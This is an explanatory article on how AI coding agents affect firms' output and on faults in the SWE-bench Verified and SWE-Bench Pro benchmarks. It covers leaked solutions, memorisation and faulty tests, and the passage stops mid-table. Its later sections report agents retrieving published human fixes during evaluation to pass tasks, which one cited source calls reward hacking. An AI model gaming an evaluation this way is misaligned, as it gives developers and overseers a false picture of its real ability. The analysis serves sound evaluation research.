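*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The records include code changes, meetings, use of AI tools, and "issues" in Jira, a program where teams list their tasks. An issue counts as resolved once the code is live.

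The firms decided for themselves when to buy AI tools. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the firms, such as hiring, Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design. In an invented example, firm A gets coding agents in March and firm B gets them in September:

1. Before March, A resolves 100 issues a month and B resolves 200.
2. From March to August, A resolves 115 a month and B resolves 220, so A has grown by 15% and B by 10%.
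3. B has no agents yet, so its 10% growth is an estimate of how much A would have grown without them.
4. The remaining 5 percentage points are the estimated effect of the agents on A.
5. When B gets agents in September, firms that still have none take over as the comparison.

The design is "staggered" because firms adopt at different times, and the final estimate combines many such comparisons.

Step 3 is the weak point because if A bought agents in preparation for expanding, it would have outgrown B anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. Researchers can also check whether adopters and non-adopters had similar trends before adoption. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes such a check for developers at a single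 company, where the earlier trends were flat. But data from before adoption may not reveal a firm's plans to expand.

A firm can also adopt a tool that many of its engineers ignore. In an earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. If half of a firm's engineers used agents and wrote 60% more code, the firm's total would rise by only 30%, assuming everyone had written the same amount before. Chen and Stratton think this dilution probably explains why their estimates are lower than those of some other studies.

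### More code, and a much smaller change in finished work

In the August version, firms that adopted agents added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 23% more pull requests. Older AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had smaller effects, of which only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues and resolved "epics", which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to rule out chance. The estimates rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, which is well below the 30% increase in code. Finished work could still have risen by 10%, which would be a substantial gain for a firm.

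Some firms may also have used the time saved to finish the same amount of work with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

Chen and Stratton published a revision on 14 November with data up to August 2026. It covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026). The other figures from the revision come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

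| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, and above +12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the limit given in the August version. This may be because the agents were newer, firms had learned to use them better, or the sample had changed. Anyone who still cites the paper to claim that agents don't increase finished work is relying on the older version. But even in the new version, finished work rose less than a third as much as lines of code.

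### Where the extra code waits

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. In the August version, according to Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), average review time rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. In the November version, according to Woodruff, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%.

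The pull requests had not become significantly larger, so Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' code probably needs more repair. Stricter approval rules could also explain part of the increase. A junior engineer told the researchers that their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one person could approve changes on the junior engineer's project, and that person could look at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

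Even if review takes no longer than before, faster coding shortens only part of the process. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that writing and testing code takes about 25–35% of software development. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours from request to release, including 30 hours of writing and testing code. If AI halved those 30 hours, the feature would take 85 hours, or 15% less, and if AI eliminated them, it would still take 70.

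If review also takes 49% longer, some or all of the saving disappears, depending on how many of the 100 hours were originally spent on review.

| Review hours before → after | Coding hours before → after | Other hours | Total with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 14.9 | 30 → 15 | 60 | 89.9 | -10% |
| 20 → 29.8 | 30 → 15 | 50 | 94.8 | -5% |
| 30 → 44.7 | 30 → 15 | 40 | 99.7 | About 0% |

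The table assumes that reviewers have time to read every pull request. Reviewers who can handle only 20 a week will still approve about 20 if developers start submitting 25. The queue then grows by five a week, and after ten weeks a new pull request waits two and a half weeks for review. The developers are producing 25% more, but the manager sees the same number of features, and each one arrives later.

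Adding reviewers is hard because they need to know the code. In the November version, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, according to Woodruff. AI could take over some of the reviewing, but it had not done so on a large scale by March 2026. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by then, but that the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

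*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivery. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from that answer. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the agents had written. That may reduce the wait for review, but an agent that misunderstood the task when writing the code could easily misunderstand it again during review.

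### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's data on their use of Copilot. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who had not, and compared how the two developers' work changed around the adoption date. For the non-adopter, they used records from exactly a year earlier, when that person was less likely to be using a similar tool without leaving a public trace.

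People often try a new tool just as they start a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on two products without AI and found very small effects, so busy periods probably don't explain most of the increase.

They estimated the effect of "interactive" agents, which work alongside the developer, and the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, which work unattended.

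| Measure | After adopting interactive agents | With all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | 17.3 times as many |
| Pull requests | +65% | 2.5 times as many |
| Releases | +20% | 1.3 times as many |

Releases in the study rose by 20%, so companies did get more software, but releases did not rise in proportion to the code. Quartz (2026) overstated this result when it wrote that the study suggests companies were wrong to expect more software from more code.

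The 741% is an average of each developer's percentage change, so people who wrote little before can strongly affect it. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. This may be one reason the increase is so much larger than the 30% in Chen and Stratton's August version, which also counted engineers who didn't use the tools.

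The estimates for code and releases also come from partly different groups of developers. The analysis of lines of code included 17,180 developers who had adopted Claude Code, but the analysis of releases included only 2,800. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to leave out anyone who had made no releases in the weeks before adoption. Some of the drop from 741% to 20% may therefore be due to the difference between the samples.

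Release counts can also understate progress. A project that publishes a new version every month will make 12 releases a year whether each contains two new features or ten.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human work. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and the human work stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

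[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to input from the previous stage, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human work. The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. The gain shrinks again at each later stage that AI doesn't speed up.

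The model helps explain why a huge increase in code can produce only a modest increase in releases. But it holds human effort at the later stages fixed, and a firm can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

The researchers also looked at whether people used the extra software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own staff, because app stores don't list it.

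### Why lines and pull requests mislead

Lines of code were already a poor measure of work before agents arrived. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study changed an average of about 42,000 lines a week before they adopted autocomplete, but the median was about 2,200. Few people can write 42,000 lines in a week, so the average probably includes copied libraries and files that other programs generated. A count of added lines also leaves out the work of a programmer who fixes a fault by deleting 500 lines.

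Agents make this worse because they can produce long code with almost no effort from the developer. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites a comparison by GitClear, a code analysis company, in which developers using AI produced roughly four times as much code but only about 12% more delivered value. GitClear's Bill Harding says some of that 12% arose because stronger developers were concentrated in the AI group.

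Pull requests are a better measure, since each one is supposed to be a usable change, but their number also depends on how developers divide the work. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports that pull requests made with AI were 18% larger.

The same post reports that full adoption of AI coding tools correlated with a 113% increase in pull requests, nearly five times the 23% that Chen and Stratton estimated from Jellyfish's data in August. Some of the difference arises because full adoption involves more than starting to use agents. The correlation may also reflect other differences between heavy users of AI and other firms, such as faster growth. The 113% figure therefore doesn't show that buying licences would double a firm's pull requests, let alone its finished features.

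### Reasons the gap may be smaller than it looks

Counting resolved issues can also mislead. A team may record a spelling correction and a new payment system as one issue each, so if AI led teams to take on larger issues, the count could stay flat despite real progress. To check for this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. This makes a general shift to larger issues less likely, but engineers may still be doing the same issues more thoroughly. In a post about an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that some of the time saved goes into extra testing, more careful reviews and tidying up old code. Such work may prevent faults later without increasing the number of issues resolved now.

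If quality also fell, even the small rise in resolved issues would overstate the benefit. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November version. That is mildly reassuring, but a misplaced button and a day-long outage count equally in this measure.

Firms that pay Jellyfish to track their engineers may be better organised than most, as Woodruff points out. They are also more likely to require reviews than a two-person start-up, where the person who writes the code may release it the same afternoon. The start-up doesn't lose the time it saves on coding to waiting for reviews, so its founders could truthfully report a much larger effect from AI tools.

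Firms may also need time to reorganise. Interactive agents spread only from early 2025, so the August version covers little more than a year of their use. Some firms were already adjusting. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% after adoption, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps improving at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The exact figures are model projections and don't deserve much confidence, but they show how heavily the gains from faster coding depend on faster review.

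The newest agents are mostly missing from both studies. The data in the August version and in Demirer and colleagues' study end more than two months before Claude Fable 5 came out, and the November version covers only the first few months after that release. A more capable agent could shorten reviews by submitting code that needs fewer corrections, or lengthen the review queue by submitting more code. Between the August and November versions, the estimated gains in both code and finished work grew, but reviews still took longer than before firms adopted agents.

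## Leaked solutions and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Studies of firms take so long that they usually don't cover the newest tools. A benchmark can score a new model within days, on the same tasks as its predecessors. From August 2024 until early 2026, AI companies announcing a new model routinely quoted its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the set, stopped reporting scores on it because many of its tests were faulty and models had seen some of the solutions during training.

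### From a bug report to a graded task

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published the original SWE-bench in 2023. They collected 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects and paired each with the pull request that resolved it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task. A user reported that a function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed when turning the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" into a formula. The hidden test gives the function the same text and checks the resulting formula, so any fix that returns the right formula and breaks nothing else will pass.

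A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is much less fair. A user noticed that a function ignored a setting called `copy`. A programmer might reasonably make the setting work, but the project's developers decided to phase it out. The hidden test therefore passes only if the code gives a warning in their exact words, including two version numbers. They agreed on that wording in a discussion the model can't see.

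To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the originals. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI dropped the task if even one of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped 68.3% in all, which left about 540. From these it kept as many of the long tasks as possible and drew the others at random to reach 500. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the Verified version. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase.

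Even without leaked solutions and faulty tests, SWE-bench Verified would cover only a small part of programming. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, Django, a toolkit for building websites. The people who screened the tasks thought an experienced engineer could do about 90% of them in under an hour. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that a maintainer wouldn't necessarily accept code that passes the tests.

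### The audit of 138 tasks

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the slowdown came from the models or the tests. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

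| Result of the review | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow test, which demands one particular way of writing the solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide test, which checks for things the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious fault | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in code that give a variable's type. The programmer who fixed this added a helper function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it. If a model corrects the diagrams without writing a function with that name, the test file will fail to load.

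The example of a wide test comes from SymPy. One of its functions solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* mod *p*, in which only the remainder after division by *p* matters. A user pointed out that it missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other reported problems, and its tests cover all three. The benchmark's description covers only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

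Reviewers had looked for these faults in 2024 but missed them. They were not necessarily experts in the projects, and it may take several failed attempts at a task before anyone notices that its test depends on a name the task description doesn't give.

### How much of the benchmark is faulty

OpenAI's headline figure of 59.4% applies to the 138 tasks it audited, not to all 500 in the benchmark. It means that 82 tasks were faulty, or 16.4% of the 500. The audit included any task that o3 had not solved *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of them many times. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) incorrectly describes all 138 as failures.

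If the reviewers judged correctly, at least 16% of the tasks have faulty tests. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Most of those probably don't have tests that reject good solutions, since o3 passed them reliably. But o3 could have memorized a name that a test requires and the task doesn't state, and the audit would also have missed tests that accept bad code.

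The earlier estimate by Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, was much lower, at 5% to 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the public leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. They reached 10% by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved.

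OpenAI's larger sample alone doesn't explain the difference. Brand and Denain found a lower rate of faults among tasks that no leading system can solve, where faults should, if anything, be more common. With 14 invalid tasks out of 40, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 22% to 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation too. OpenAI's larger teams of reviewers probably noticed more faults or had a stricter idea of a fair test, though Brand and Denain had also meant to be strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still quotes the 5% to 10% figure.

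If all 82 faulty tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was only about 13 tasks below that, so the audit seemed to explain why progress had slowed. But in April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter said they had doubted such a score was possible.

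A score of 93.9% leaves about 30 failures, so the model passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks even if all its failures were among them. Most of these tasks were evidently not impossible, though OpenAI had called them "extremely difficult or impossible". A model may pass one by guessing a sensible name like `get_annotation`, by noticing the other two faults in SymPy's function and repairing them unasked, or by remembering the answer.

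### How a fix gets into a model's memory

A public bug fix can enter a model's training data more than once, because release notes may describe the change and other websites copy the notes and the code. A model learns to predict the text it is trained on, and it can reproduce some passages almost word for word, especially ones that appear many times. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so copies of the fixes have had years to spread.

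Remembering the fix helps a model most when the test requires something that the task description leaves out. When the description is clear and the test is fair, remembering the fix may save the model some work, but a good model would probably have passed anyway.

For example, the tests for one Django task require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps arrived "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, as the release notes mention. The model then added the parameter because hidden tests might check for it. It still had to write working code, but it had recalled the one detail that a programmer without that knowledge would have had to guess.

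This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them the model solved from memory.

Solutions can leak in other ways. A project's folder normally contains a record of its changes, and if that record runs past the date of the bug report, an agent can look up the human fix during the test. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks internet access. Some bug reports also include a suggested fix. Brand and Denain don't count that as a flaw, because real users often suggest fixes.

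### What three models could recite

OpenAI also tested recall directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the reference patch and adjust its approach between turns, while a second model judged how much the answers revealed. OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had given away too much. All three models could recite details of at least some tasks. OpenAI published one strong example from each model, though the examples differ more than its descriptions suggest.

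Gemini 3 Flash gave the most complete answer. The task was to fix a bug in Django that allowed usernames to end in an invisible line break. Given little more than the task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames, the file it belongs in and the line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from another Django report and recalled the two lines that the fix had added, which make the login function stop early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the lines before the code that looks for a username under another label, such as an email address, when they should come after it. With GPT-5.2's version, a site where people log in by email would reject them all. Its answer included a warning that it was approximate, and the model might well have put the lines in the right place if it had been given the code.

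Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix deleted those lines, so any agent working on the task would find them in the file it had been asked to repair, and reciting them gives it little advantage. The example is good evidence that Anthropic's training data included Astropy's old code, but much weaker evidence that the model knew the solution.

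Song's small study used the same three tasks and six others, running Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each. On each of the two Django tasks, the model gave five identical answers within seconds, without any analysis, and they closely matched the reference patch. The model hadn't seen the project's files, yet its patches fitted them and passed the tests. On the Astropy task, its answers varied, took longer and began with reasoning. Identical answers can also occur without recall if a small bug has only one obvious fix, and nine tasks are too few to estimate how common recall is.

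### Disguising the code

If models rely on memory, their scores should fall when familiar code looks different. An earlier paper, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), found that models could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time from the bug report alone. According to Song, the best result for projects outside the benchmark was 53%. Some of the correct answers therefore came from clues in the reports, which often mention the part of the program that failed, but the gap suggests that familiarity helped too.

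Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, went further and disguised the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near each bug so that it did the same thing in a different way. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They ran the tests to make sure the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

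| Model and tasks | Original code | Disguised code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | -11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | -8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | -6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with most evidence of leaks | 56.7% | 42.3% | -14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own. Rewording the bug reports made almost no difference. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, and submitted the same fix both times.

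The researchers included the last row to check whether the disguise simply makes every task harder. It's a weak check, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of those 110 tasks. A proportional drop would have been only four or five tasks, which random variation could hide. The number of actions is better evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on the old tasks but by only 8% on the new ones.

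Even so, the drops don't measure cheating, since a developer with ten years of Django experience would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it. A model's familiarity with Django benefits someone who maintains a Django site, but it doesn't help with a company's private code. Developers who work on such code should therefore expect less than the original scores suggest.

The same researchers tested whether the models had memorized specific tasks by showing each model the bug report piece by piece, without the code. Human judges found signs of recall in more than 65% of tasks for every model, though the model may often have named only a file or function. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual patch or its tests.

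How much a model remembers also depends on who trained it. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests agents on rebuilding whole programs from a specification, and measures what share of the 12-token runs in their code also occur in the original (tokens are roughly words and symbols). For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of the runs matched on 24 to 30 of the tasks. Eight other models did not reach half on any task. If the same is true of SWE-bench, leaks may change how models rank as well as raise their scores.

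### Near-duplicates

A company can filter benchmark tasks out of its training data, but the usual filters look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied what these filters miss by searching the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark task in different words. In one pair, both items ask for a function that flattens a list of lists, but the wording and code differ.

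They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from Codeforces, a programming contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half of the MBPP exercises. Its score rose by 8.7 points on that half and by 7.2 points on the other half. With exact copies, the score rose by 16.6 points on the copied half and by only 2.4 on the other half. Exact copies mostly taught the model particular answers, while near-duplicates taught it how to solve that kind of exercise.

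In another experiment, they mixed near-duplicates of puzzles from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, into training data at about the rate they had estimated for real training data. Each copied puzzle had four near-duplicates among 10,000 training examples. Three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the MuSR puzzles that had not been copied than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without the duplicates got worse.

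Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains shallow when they don't carry over to similar benchmarks. The gains on MuSR didn't appear to carry over, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the comparison benchmark, so the comparison is a poor test. After the MBPP training, Olmo 3's score on a second set of Python exercises rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary learning.

The study did not include SWE-bench, where a near-duplicate might be another project's fix for usernames that end in a line break. A model that had learned from that fix would have an advantage on the Django task, but it would also be better at fixing the same bug for a real user.

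### Scoring without the remembered tasks

OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Anthropic kept reporting them and checked how much memorization affected them. It had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's patches with the reference patch and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. Anthropic told the Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. It also checked for copied comments, then scored the models again without the tasks where it suspected memorization. Mythos Preview's published score of 93.9% still includes all 500 tasks.

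With all tasks included, Mythos Preview led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's main setting removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. This shrank the lead by at most 3.5 points, leaving at least 9.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. The lead remained substantial at other settings too. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern of scores is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. Anthropic reports in *Claude Opus 4.7* that this later model's improvement over Opus 4.6 also holds without the flagged tasks.

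This is good evidence that copying whole solutions doesn't explain the improvement, but weaker evidence about the kind of memory that matters most. A model that remembers only the name `edit_only` and writes the rest itself may produce a patch that looks little like the original. A check for similar code could easily miss it, even though the name decided whether the model passed.

Another remedy is to write new tasks. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had engineers invent problems based on public projects. They compared agents' work on two kinds of task with the reference solutions and found no clear evidence of leaks. Models may have been trained on these projects, but the new problems had no published solutions to memorize.

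### How many points the faults are worth

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so a published score may be too high or too low. In an invented example, 100 of the 500 tasks have faulty tests, and a model passes 90% of the sound tasks and 4% of the faulty ones. A second model is equally capable but can also reproduce leaked solutions to a quarter of the sound tasks and a quarter of the faulty ones, and it passes all of those.

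| | Sound tasks passed (of 400) | Faulty tasks passed (of 100) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 360 | 4 | 72.8% |
| Remembers a quarter of the solutions | 370 | 28 | 79.6% |
| No memory, after repair of all the tests | 360 | 90 | 90.0% |

Memorized solutions add 34 passes, 24 of them on the faulty tasks, which make up only a fifth of the benchmark. The two models are equally good at programming, yet one scores 6.8 points higher, which is more than the best real score had risen in six months. Both published scores are also below the 90% that either model would get on a fair test without leaks.

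Nobody has measured these quantities for the real benchmark. OpenAI showed that models remember some tasks, but not how many of those tasks they would have failed without that memory. Its evidence therefore doesn't establish its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. The large lead that remained after Anthropic's check is evidence against that conclusion.

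In a Hacker News thread reproduced on Brian Lovin's website, one commenter trusts the benchmark to separate a model that scores 40% from one that scores 90%, but not 90% from 93%. That seems about right, because a difference of three points is 15 tasks, and at least 82 tasks have faulty tests. Brand and Denain also note a far larger gap between harnesses. The model DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its maker reported 57.6% with others.

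OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

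## SWE-Bench Pro, its faults and its repair

OpenAI began recommending SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and stopped on 8 July, less than five months later. Scale AI, which made the benchmark and sells data and evaluations to AI developers, released a revised version on 22 September. It produced the revision with Reflection AI, a company that builds its own models.

### Built to avoid the old faults

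In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the faults in SWE-bench Verified. They collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages, with at most 100 from any one project. The human solutions changed an average of 107 lines in four files. To reduce leaks into training data, they used public projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, and bought private code from start-ups. They published 731 of the tasks, and nearly all reported scores are for those.

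People also rewrote the task descriptions, added lists of requirements and named any functions that the hidden tests would call. That should have prevented problems like the one with the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests required a function name that nobody had mentioned. Deng and colleagues reported that people had verified every task.

OpenAI conceded in February that SWE-Bench Pro was "not perfect". It argued for switching from SWE-bench Verified mainly because the newer benchmark showed less evidence of leaks. Models reproduced details of far fewer of its tasks, and none could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI had audited Verified's tests but not yet SWE-Bench Pro's. Others also used SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, charts models' scores on it since GPT-4o.

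### What the audits found

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an independent reviewer posted an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks on an online forum and urged developers not to switch. The most common fault was tests that checked too little. In one task, users must be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task's tests reject correct code because they were written when a bug in the software made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". A second reviewer checked the whole public set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting this to the SWE-Bench Pro project.

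OpenAI began its own audit with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined each task several times and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. In one broken task, the description specifies one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two.

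Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the estimate could be too low. The filter probably caught strict tests more easily than lenient ones. When a capable model's good code fails a strict test, someone may investigate, but bad code that passes a lenient test looks like any other success. The auditors disagreed most about lenient tests. OpenAI's agents considered them the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark and OpenAI's engineers in 9.4%, while the forum reviewer found them more often than any other fault.

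By July the best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The leading model must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, as on SWE-bench Verified. The rise exaggerates progress. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, but the leaderboard now lists it at 41.8% with a high reasoning setting. The leaderboard also combines runs limited to 50 turns with runs allowed 250. About 18 of the 57 points may therefore come from different settings rather than better models.

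### Copying the published fix

The human fixes for the public tasks are still online, and an agent with internet access may find them. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model had copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access, the model still solved 237 of those 351. Copying therefore seems to have decided the result on the other 114 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

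Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found a similar problem at the code editor company Cursor. An AI auditor concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts. With access to published fixes closed, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That 14.1-point drop is large, but much smaller than one would expect from the 63% alone.

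The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so open access makes progress look faster than it is. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark Jain also tested, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points with closed access. Open access can also distort comparisons between companies, since GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

Most new work has no published solution, so a score that depends on finding one is a poor guide to how well a model will do that work. This is true even though a developer would be right to use an existing fix. Scale's private tasks avoid this problem. In Scale's early runs, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, and GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9% respectively. The private scores may also be lower because those tasks are harder.

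Agents also had other ways to get credit without solving a task. For the revised benchmark, Dan and colleagues cut off internet access while the agent works and grade its code in a fresh copy of the project. These measures don't stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data.

### How the revision worked

Scale had already put the tasks through an automated audit, which flagged 387 of them, and engineers had revised those until about 700 of the 731 passed. The next round of checks still flagged 200. It worked as follows:

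1. An AI agent compared each task's instructions with its hidden tests and reference patch, and a human auditor reviewed the flags. Separately, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two harnesses, and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's.
2. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the flags. If a hidden test checked some behaviour, the instructions had to state that behaviour, but not how to program it. The engineers didn't alter tests to fit the instructions. If the fault lay in the tests, they set the task aside.
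3. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, solved each repaired task from the text alone. The team kept the repair only if this engineer's code passed the hidden tests.
4. A final review of the whole set led to changes in 340 more tasks.

The engineers rejected the AI audits' flags on 45 tasks, so the audits were useful for finding possibly faulty tasks but not reliable enough to decide which ones were faulty. In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

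| Fault | Example | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
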